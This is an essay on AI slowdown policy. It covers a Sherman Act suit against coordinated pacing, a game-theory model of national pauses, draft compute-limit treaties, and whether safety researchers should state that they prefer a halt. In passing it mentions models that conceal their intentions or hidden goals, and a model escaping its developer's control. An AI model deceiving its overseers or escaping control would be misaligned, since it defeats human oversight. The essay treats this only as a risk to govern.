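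American companies that agree to slow down together may be violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly is at least close to being one.

On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on these grounds. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that a coordinated slowdown makes subscriptions worth less. They date the agreement mainly to 12 September (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). That day, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. The plaintiffs also cite the statement that AI company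 employees signed in July.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case built on the executives' public statements, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, and the plaintiffs take this as a sign that he knew the legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, which the plaintiffs take as proof of intent. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

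Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, and the plaintiffs would also have to show that the deal harmed subscribers. Lehane's remark may be harder for the defendants to explain. But even a doubtful suit can discourage companies from talking to each other, since the plaintiffs are asking for an injunction and three times their losses.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, so any company could still halt alone, and a law could still require all of them to halt. The suit threatens private agreements, which companies in the middle column would need if the government did nothing.

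An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that in October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

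Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies and courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision on a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous construction, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is more optimistic and thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

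Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Department of Justice states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. These letters do not bind private plaintiffs, so they would not have prevented the September suit. Companies can probably share test methods and safety standards under existing law. An agreement not to train a larger model before a certain date is legally much riskier. A law ordering the delay would make such an agreement unnecessary, but it would not bind developers in China.

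### When would a country choose to stop?

Opponents of a halt often say that self-interest would keep every country in the race. After the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that stopping can be in a country's interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement.

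In the model, two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to pause or race. A country that wins the race safely scores 1. If its rival wins safely, it scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both countries score −*C*. *C* can be greater than 1 because extinction may be much worse than winning is good.

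Racing makes a country more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk. The chance of winning also depends on the capability gap between the countries and on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When *σ* is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees a win.

Let *q* be a country's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, and *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85. A country does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

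*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × (1 − *q*) − 1.

It does best to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^((1 − *s*)/*σ*) − 1) × (1 − *q*) − 1.

For two equally capable countries, so that *q* is one-half, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Joint pause is stable if *C* is at least | Pausing alone pays if *C* is at least |
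|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race, which the paper calls "Preemption". If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause without needing any assurance ("Safe Harmony"). Between these figures, each country pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race ("Trust"), much like the careful developer in the left-hand column. More uncertainty or a smaller prize lowers both thresholds, which makes a pause easier to sustain.

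The model also produces a situation called "Subversion", in which only the leader pauses. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. The leader then pauses once *C* reaches about 1, even if its rival keeps racing, but the laggard joins it only once *C* reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the laggard would use the leader's pause to catch up, which is what opponents of a unilateral American halt fear.

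The model's assumptions are more favorable to a moratorium than real conditions would be. When both countries pause, one still goes on to win, with no risk and no penalty for the delay. This is closer to careful development than to a halt of uncertain length. The paper also predicts that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. It treats each country as a single rational actor, though it notes that a governing party facing an election may care more about short-term results.

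Even so, the conditions for a pause are surprisingly easy to meet. Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning a technology race is good. A government that agreed and believed the 15% figure would pause even in the top row. So if governments keep racing, it is probably because they don't believe the risk is that high or because domestic politics stops them from pausing.

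Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit the same year, and the safety institutes that followed. More recent American policy points the other way. Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September 2026, he gathered AI companies at the White House to endorse a set of terms. Basu (2026) summed them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

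### What would a treaty need?

Countries in the Trust situation need a way to know that the other side has stopped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty to address this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. Other countries would join because they accepted the danger, wanted access to AI infrastructure or feared sanctions.

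The treaty would limit the number of basic arithmetic operations, known as FLOP, used to train a model:

- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10²² FLOP would be free of controls.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of today's frontier models.

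To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips, record new ones as they left the factory, and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²². The rule would make a large secret training run very slow but leave small violations easy.

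Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have physical access to declared sites at first, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of the checking. The checks would need to show whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system a "pause button" and describes the controls in more detail. Some would be built into the hardware, such as a cap on how much computation a chip can perform or a licence that must be renewed for the chip to keep working. Others would trace chips from manufacture to customer, with identity checks on buyers like those in banking. The rest are legal, including export controls and production quotas. The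 paper compares the system to taxation, in which legislators define what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for cheats afterwards. It concedes that some of the hardware controls are not ready to use.

They prefer limiting computing power to testing for dangerous abilities, because a test can miss dangers nobody has thought of. To keep the limit from becoming outdated, they would have an expert panel lower it whenever a model matched the performance of earlier ones with less computation. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

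The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. Large data centres are easier to detect because they need a lot of electricity and specialised chips, but a few researchers can test an idea on modest equipment and keep the result to themselves. To find such research, the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, which work better in countries where people can speak freely.

The draft acknowledges that it would give up the American lead, impose large losses on investors, and expose some secrets to inspectors. It also concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggests a staged introduction.

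A treaty also needs conditions for ending it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none had specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved. Most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave early. The draft's conditions for ending the restrictions include expert agreement that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

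Finke looks for conditions for restarting development that track the real danger, that all sides can check, and that leave governments enough freedom to stay in the treaty. These aims conflict. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that wouldn't show that restarting was safe, and companies could spend the time preparing to restart at full speed. An expert council could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict. Making the restart depend on a period without AI accidents would give its opponents a motive to cause one.

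Finke would postpone the question. Restrictions would apply for five years while a new organisation drew up the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If every capable country had joined, he would allow no early exit.

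Past treaties have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted detailed checks on their nuclear missiles under the START treaty of 1991. But the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and an AI treaty without inspections would deserve little trust. Even with inspections, a government could change its mind and withdraw, as the United States did from a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and North Korea did from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 2003.

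### Should the United States pause before it has a deal with China?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He would seek a safety agreement with China and welcomes a hotline between the American and Chinese governments for reporting AI incidents. He would still keep the controls that stop China from buying the best American chips. In a policy paper, Anthropic likewise credits these controls with helping democracies keep a large lead in computing power, and says democracies must lead in AI.

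The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first and hold talks with China afterwards. Lifland writes that pausing would show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed set on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down by other means.

Amodei and Lifland's group disagree less about China than the slogans suggest. Amodei wants an agreement with China, and Lifland's group would not let China win the race if China refused to stop racing. They disagree mainly about what the US would lose by pausing and whether a pause would make an agreement more likely.

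How much the United States would lose by pausing depends on the size of its lead. Finke puts the lead at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone. Treaties usually take longer than that. The talks that led to the missile defence treaty took two and a half years, and those for START took nine. An American pause that lasted until a full treaty was ready would therefore probably use up the whole lead, unless China slowed down too. Lifland's plan to resume limits the damage only if American leaders notice early enough that the talks are failing, and negotiators may miss this if the talks are long and friendly.

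But Amodei's own plan has a similar problem, because the extra year or two he hopes to get for alignment research is also longer than the American lead. He can't count on that much safe delay unless chip controls lengthen the lead or China cooperates. Lifland, who thinks researchers need many years, concludes that an international agreement is probably unavoidable. If he is right about how long alignment will take, keeping the American lead would not be enough to make AI safe.

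Nobody knows how China's leaders would respond to an American pause. They might see it as proof that the danger is real, or as a chance to overtake. In the example of the two developers, stopping first made sense if it raised the rival's chance of stopping from 20% to 50%, but not if it raised that chance only to 40%. A short pause with a published end date would be a way to find out how China would respond without giving up much. Continued chip controls might make the pause less convincing, since China could suspect that the real aim was to keep it behind.

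The two sides also weigh the dangers differently. Amodei thinks a pause could leave an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, which he would consider a catastrophe. Lifland's group worries more that superintelligence will escape human control, which would be as bad for China as for everyone else. The greater this shared danger, the less it matters who wins the race, and the better the chances of a deal. Amodei seems to accept some of this logic, since he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

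Agreement between the United States and China might not be enough either. According to the treaty proposal, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years without global enforcement. In a reply to Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on the scale he describes. It calls for a United Nations process on verification.

The AI Futures Project had already proposed a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The group knew that Congress was gridlocked and relations with China were tense. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, said in Axios' *First look* that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

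## Should those who warn of the risk say which policy they would prefer?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend a slowdown that they do not expect governments to accept. Many others who warn about AI campaign instead for something attainable, such as mandatory testing, and do not say whether they would prefer a halt. Some critics within the field think these campaigners should tell the public which they would prefer.

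### The case for candour

Connor Leahy, one of the company heads who signed the 2023 pause letter, was among the harshest of these critics. When Leahy and Alfour (2023) discussed a moratorium with researchers, investors and politicians, they kept hearing that it would be great to halt progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. But the people they spoke to considered a halt infeasible and thought that anyone who asked for it would lose influence over the things that were feasible. They concluded that it was better to be tactical, while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour answer that these people are lying anyway, because lying includes "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things".

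Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or stop when its models reach certain levels of dangerous ability. They accused safety researchers of praising these policies far more loudly than they admitted that they privately wanted a halt. Opponents could then treat a moratorium as a fringe demand, and people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that most of the safety community disagreed with them.

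In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that candour is also more persuasive. By courage he means naming the real problem plainly, which a speaker can do politely. In the online discussion of the essay, he imagines a developer who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares finds the developer's conduct perhaps a bit cowardly but the statement courageous. He has less respect for someone who fears superintelligence most but talks only about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons.

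Soares's evidence that candour persuades is thin, as he partly admits. At one dinner he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared, and the boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and praising a book commits a person to much less than backing a treaty does.

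California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. A friend of Soares who helped write it thought a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares thought the actual bill was already too mild. He argues that people who really feared extinction would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports, so politicians took the bill for a scheme to protect big companies from competition. He concedes that the veto is consistent with both explanations.

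*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, 2025) argues that people who join AI companies to make them safer should say publicly if they would prefer a ban to the present race. They can call a coordinated ban plan A, and their own work plan B for as long as plan A is out of reach. Bagiński and Buteau compare this to nuclear arms control, where the United States kept building warheads but made clear that it would rather have an agreement. They add that employees with influence should press their company to let staff speak without retaliation, and should say publicly if it refuses. Buteau thinks public support for a ban is more loyal to the employer than the usual internal lobbying for voluntary precautions, because a ban would also bind the company's rivals.

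The purpose of stating a preference is to create common knowledge. A politician may suspect that experts want a halt but not dare to propose one without knowing whether those experts would support it. According to one participant in the discussion of the essay, some politicians who hear about the danger ask whether the experts support stopping or just want more money for their own projects.

The three texts share an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

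1. Some people who warn about AI believe that a halt would be better than the present course.
2. Politicians and the public rely on them to judge how serious the danger is and what would be enough to deal with it.
3. If they promote a milder policy without mentioning that belief, their audience will conclude that they consider the milder policy enough.
4. This mistake does harm, because it makes a halt look like a fringe idea and keeps its supporters from finding one another.
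5. People should not knowingly leave others with a harmful false belief about a grave matter if they can correct it at a reasonable price.
6. The price of saying that they would prefer a halt is reasonable.

So those who warn of the risk should say publicly which policy they would prefer. The fourth premise depends partly on whether such statements have any effect, and the sixth depends partly on what employers tolerate. The third and fifth are about honesty and hold much more for some people than for others.

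### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Leahy and Alfour stretch the word "lying" beyond its ordinary sense of asserting something you believe to be false. One reader objected that the people they describe are at most misleading their audience, and that the essay would have been much better if it had said so. The definition also covers a man who never mentions that he takes iron tablets, since he predictably leaves people thinking that he doesn't, yet nobody would call him a liar. It matters whether his listeners would expect him to mention it.

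Suppose that a researcher would prefer a joint halt but has come to the US Senate to promote mandatory testing.

| What she says | What a senator will probably conclude | Duty she breaches |
|---|---|---|
| "Testing would make development safe enough." | She thinks a halt is unnecessary | Not to assert what she believes is false |
| "Testing is the sensible middle way between a halt and doing nothing." | She thinks a halt would go too far | Not to deceive |
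| "Testing would catch some dangerous models," with no mention of a halt | It depends on what else he knows about her | To inform, if she has that duty |
| "I would prefer a joint halt, but testing can pass this year." | What she really thinks | None |

On a matter this serious, the second answer is nearly as bad as the first, because the senator ends up with much the same false belief. The second answer also resembles a real case. Leahy and Alfour complain that ARC, a research group that promoted scaling policies, described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Whether that misled anyone depends on what the people at ARC privately thought.

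The duty to inform is weaker, and it applies only to some people, because of their role or what they have already said. An engineer who never comments on policy misleads nobody about her views, but a scientist who testifies to Congress has invited people to rely on her judgement, and she comes close to misleading them if she leaves out her main conclusion. Someone who is asked directly which policy she prefers can honestly decline to answer, but she cannot honestly say she has no view if she has one.

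So the third premise is often true of prominent advocates and often false of ordinary staff. Bagiński and Buteau can still give ordinary staff a reason to speak, since each additional voice helps create common knowledge. That reason makes it good to speak out, but it doesn't make silence deceptive.

It is also unclear how many people were hiding anything. Leahy and Alfour base their accusation on private conversations, which outsiders can't check. One researcher they accused of silence replied that he had often said publicly that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, usually adding that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another critic pointed out that many of the accused thought policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%.

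The same reader who objected to the word "lying" also said it isn't dishonest to promote one's second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this "isn't remotely dishonest" unless they conceal their preference for $20 elsewhere. It would be dishonest to claim that nobody needs more than $15. Similarly, a researcher can spend all her time campaigning for a testing law as long as she doesn't present testing as enough.

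The comparison with wage campaigners is a little too favourable to researchers who keep quiet about the policy they prefer. Voters expect wage campaigners to want more than they ask for, and $15 is plainly a step towards $20. Few voters have any idea what AI researchers want, and a testing law might even make a halt less likely by reassuring people. Because voters can't guess that a researcher would prefer a halt, she has more reason to say so than a campaigner has to say she wants $20.

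### "It won't happen" and "it would go wrong"

Someone who says "I don't back a halt" may think a halt would be a good policy but not expect it to happen, or may think governments would carry it out badly.

Suppose a researcher scores the present course at 60 out of 100, a well-run joint halt at 90 and a botched one at 40. If she gives governments a 30% chance of running a halt well, an attempt scores 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55 on average, and at a 50% chance it scores 65. She should support an attempt if she puts the chance above 40% and oppose it below that.

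This decision doesn't depend on how likely governments are to attempt a halt. If the chance of an attempt is *t*, it changes the expected score by *t* × (55 − 60) in the first case and *t* × (65 − 60) in the second. A small *t* makes the loss or gain smaller but never turns one into the other. "It won't happen" is therefore a good reason to work on something else, but a poor reason to say that one doesn't support a halt. The prediction is also partly self-fulfilling, since politicians who never hear experts support a halt are less likely to attempt one.

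The advocates of candour attack only the first reason. Someone who says she expects a botched halt is accurately reporting her view of the policy on offer. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, gives a reason of this kind. It warns that campaigning for a pause now might produce only a "partial pause", which would apply only in some countries, or would stop large training runs but not the improvement of methods and hardware. Such a pause might end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities and a more intense international race.

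People often hold both views. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bagiński and Buteau that he did not think a ban was "remotely politically tractable", and also that governments of realistic competence would probably implement it badly. Bagiński and Buteau's criticism applies only to his first point. Anyone who makes the second point can still add in one sentence, if it is true, that a well-run halt would be best, which would make it their first-best policy in the strict sense.

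### Reasons for reticence

Stating a policy without its conditions can misinform people as badly as saying nothing. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote that a global moratorium on all progress in AI capabilities "for the next few decades" would be a substantial improvement on the status quo. A headline would report only the moratorium, without the rest of the employee's view. The employee was about 70% confident in the claim, and much less confident if the moratorium did not cover improvements in hardware and algorithms. The employee thought a controlled slowdown by a factor of five to ten, with the option to pause, would probably be better still, and was not campaigning for a moratorium in 2025 because the political will did not exist.

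Critics of Leahy and Alfour argued that climate scientists helped their cause by saying the danger was real, but would have damaged it if they had all felt obliged to add that ending capitalism would solve the problem. The reply was that a speaker can say both what would solve the problem and what she thinks will work in practice. Ordinary voters may not follow the distinction, but officials who read detailed proposals can. One participant suggested including both points in every such proposal and leaving them off bumper stickers. This is a sensible compromise, since officials most need to know what the experts would prefer.

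An expert on models may also know little about policy. Someone who can show that a model conceals its intentions has no special knowledge of chip smuggling or Chinese politics, yet the public may defer to her on all three. A co-author of the 2025 essay answered that experts needn't judge when a pause should begin. They need only say that a coordinated stop would be far better than the race, because the race risks extinction. This answers only part of the objection, since even that comparison assumes that someone could enforce a stop without creating worse dangers. An expert can address the remaining part by saying which of her views come from her own research and which from other people's.

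People who ask for a policy they cannot get may lose credibility and hurt others who want something similar. Congressional staff judge proposals quickly, partly by who brings them. If amateurs ask for something hopeless, staff may already have dismissed the idea when a better-prepared group brings a similar one six months later. One signatory of the 2023 pause letter now thinks it was somewhat premature, and worries that early calls use up political will that a later pause would need.

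These risks fall mainly on people who campaign for a halt. A researcher who mentions that she would prefer one while presenting a milder bill risks less. The risks have probably also fallen since 2023, now that chief executives talk about slowing down and polls show wide support for a pause. Concealing the preference is risky too, because an official who learns that an adviser privately wanted a halt will wonder what else the adviser left out.

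The weakest part of Bagiński and Buteau's proposal is its request that their community praise employees who speak out and be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who join a company and don't. One commenter called this a threat. One of the pair replied that they never meant to make people say things they don't believe, and compared the norm to the dirty looks people give someone who takes all the pizza. But if friends and colleagues approve only of those who want a ban, some people will say they want one without meaning it. Politicians would then learn much less from such statements, which would defeat the purpose of asking for them.

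Many safety researchers do not favour a halt, so the first premise is not true of them. Nanda doubts that alignment is so hard that every plan without a ban must fail, and he asked his critics to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that corruption is the explanation. An OpenAI employee rejected a pause because it would deprive people of the benefits of AI and build up an overhang, but was happy to support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. To be candid, these people need to say what they think when they advise others, but they don't need to sign anything. Their silence is poor evidence that they secretly favour a halt.

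### Camps and companies

Tegmark wants people to say which of two camps they are in. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he describes Camp A, which wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because someone will build it anyway, and Camp B, which does not want to race at all. Members of both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The 2025 statement separates the camps, and Tegmark says making people aware of the difference was one of its main goals. He invited employees who were afraid to sign alone to say how many colleagues would have to sign with them.

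By his account, Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. Amodei may never have fit this description of Camp A, and he doesn't now, because he wants governments to help limit the pace of development.

The division leaves out others too. One reader was annoyed that Tegmark ignored people who want global coordination, also prepare for a world without it, and think that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone. Another proposed a third group that is unsure whether alignment or a halt will succeed and therefore supports work on both. A critic called this third group "fake", saying that people who claim to belong to it support racing in practice. That may be true of some of them, but the position itself is coherent. It may even be common. In an informal poll of about 30 readers of the forum where Tegmark's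 essay appeared, the most popular option was a global pause now. Hardly anyone wanted a unilateral pause, and most respondents strongly opposed never building AGI. Such a small, self-selected sample proves little, but the answers suggest that the difference between a joint and a unilateral halt matters at least as much as the difference between the camps.

Several readers also feared that the essay would create the factions it describes. They pointed to climate change in the United States, where opinion became tied to party identity and doubt about human causes grew even as the evidence mounted. A defender of Tegmark replied that people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it have very different aims, and that treating them as allies hides this. Both worries are reasonable. Asking people which policy they prefer, and under what conditions, would reveal the same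 disagreement without making anyone join a side. It is also easier to revise a view about policy than to leave a camp.

A public request in 2023 asked OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to be similarly candid by publishing their views, including their uncertainties. None of the three had responded to the pause letter, or to Yudkowsky's article a week later calling for an indefinite moratorium. The request suggested conditional offers, such as a promise to pause if a named rival accepted certain terms. It also allowed that silence is sometimes the best strategy, in which case a company should say that it is staying silent for now and when it expects to say more.

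A company's conditional offer to stop can be more useful than a statement from any of its employees, because a careful developer's decision to stop can depend on how likely its rival is to stop too, and the rival's public offer is direct evidence of that likelihood. Amodei's 2026 essays come close to the kind of answer requested.

### A model statement

Open letters are a poor way to state a first-best policy because they have to suit everyone who signs. One example is the employees' letter of July 2026 on pacing, which OpenAI helped to word, according to Axios. The letter begins by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares complained that the letter understates the danger, and remarked that engineers would not talk this way about a bridge that might well collapse. Mowshowitz agreed but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth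 the signatures it gained. Even with this wording, 267 of the 1,134 people on an early copy of the signatory list chose to stay anonymous.

Signatories can solve this problem by adding a statement of their own. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one by Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who endorsed the letter and explained where he differed from its tone. Thomas put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40%, and warned that his numbers were rough and changed from day to day. He thought avoiding catastrophe was a more pressing reason to slow down than realising AI's potential. He also listed what he would do with the extra time, including independent audits of AI companies and better methods for seeing what goes on inside models. Politicians could learn much more from this statement than from his signature, although he didn't say what kind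 of slowdown he would choose or what would change his mind.

General expressions of regret are less useful. In 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Many readers welcomed this as a call to stop. But Nanda pointed out that someone who opposes any ban and expects to solve alignment in time could say the same.

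A fuller statement would give the speaker's estimate of the risk, her first-best policy and its conditions, the policy she backs now, and what would change her mind. An imaginary alignment researcher at an AI company might write:

> I speak for myself, not my employer. If development goes on as it is, I think there is roughly a 15% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad within 20 years. This is a judgement based on the faults I see in current models, and colleagues I respect would say 2% or 60%. If I could choose, every country able to train frontier models would stop training more capable ones for three years, and inspectors would check the large data centres. After that, training would resume in stages, if independent testers could show that the methods for controlling the next models worked. I know a lot about models and much less about treaties, so I rely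 on other people when I say inspections could work. I would not want my company to stop alone for three years, because I expect less careful developers would take the lead. I don't expect such an agreement soon, so for now I support permanent access for outside evaluators, a legal duty to report incidents, and talks with China about inspections. I don't think these measures are enough to make the present course acceptably safe. I would stop supporting a halt if we learned to detect hidden goals reliably, even in models trained to conceal them, or if it became clear that countries could easily cheat. I would want my company to stop alone if one of our models escaped our control and we could not explain why.

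If a journalist has room for only one sentence, the researcher could say that she would like all the leading developers to stop together, and that until they do she supports outside checks on each of them.

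## Does it change anything when people inside the companies speak out?

The case for candour assumes that a statement from inside an AI company does some good. Soares and Nanda argued about this in 2025 in the discussion under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. Soares thought it would matter if even a few employees asked for a stop. Nanda thought those employees would change little and would lose influence over their employers. The following summer, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the pace of AI development. The letter got plenty of attention, but it is a poor test of who was right because two of the largest employers endorsed it.

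### Would a dozen people be enough?

Soares sees a big difference between companies saying that AI is very risky and companies asking governments to shut everyone down, themselves included. People notice that nobody inside the companies asks for a shutdown, and they conclude that the danger can't be as serious as the companies say. Soares said he had heard this reaction from several elected officials.

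How much an official should conclude from silence depends on how hard he thinks it is to speak. Suppose he believes that 40% of a company's safety researchers would prefer a joint halt, and he meets one who doesn't mention it. If he thinks 90% of those who want a halt keep quiet, he should lower his estimate of the chance that she wants one only to 37.5%. If he thinks speaking is easy and only 20% would keep quiet, he should lower it to about 12%. So officials misread silence mainly when they underestimate the pressure on employees. Nanda thinks audiences should always assume that someone who represents a large company in public isn't fully speaking their mind. He admitted that people who heard his podcast interviews might not assume this, and might draw some wrong conclusions.

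Nanda doubted that a handful of safety researchers could add much when famous scientists such as Hinton were already warning of the danger and chief executives were not asking for a stop. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would ask for every company to be shut down. He thought that even if half of the companies' safety staff did so, the other half would sincerely disagree, and officials would see a divided profession. Soares accepted that 50 might be hard to reach, but he thought that if 12 respected people at one company spoke out, their colleagues would find it easier to do the same, and their chief executive might eventually join them.

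Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain why a few people speaking out can sometimes matter. In a hypothetical company, 100 researchers all privately want a joint halt. One will say so unprompted, another once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. If the second person waited for two colleagues instead of one, the first would speak and nobody would follow, even though everyone still wanted a halt. A dozen people speaking together would then set off the whole chain, but they would prompt nobody else to speak if all the others were waiting for 50. Outsiders can't see these thresholds, and employees may not know their own.

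The two men disagreed less about ordinary staff. Nanda suggested that anyone who wanted to change a company's culture should write an internal memo, which would be less likely to embarrass the company than a public statement. Soares agreed that honest internal efforts were probably better for a researcher with no public profile. But he still wanted researchers who give interviews and think a stop would be better to say so in a friendly aside.

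A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind sided with Soares. In his experience, most people in an institution follow what others seem to think, so quiet persuasion achieves little and a few honest people can have a lot of influence. He pointed to Washington, where the release of ChatGPT swept away years of cautious inside work. Another participant drew the opposite lesson from the same case, arguing that officials changed their minds because of a product anyone could try and that brave statements had little to do with it. The employees' 2026 letter bears on this disagreement too, because it came out one week after a frightening incident.

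### What did the employees ask for in July 2026?

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. Its signatories say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that AI progress could then outrun human control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

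The list had 1,134 names on the first day. By 4 August it had more than 1,300, according to the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company. Nanda also signed, and said it was "obviously good" to make sure the option of slowing down exists.

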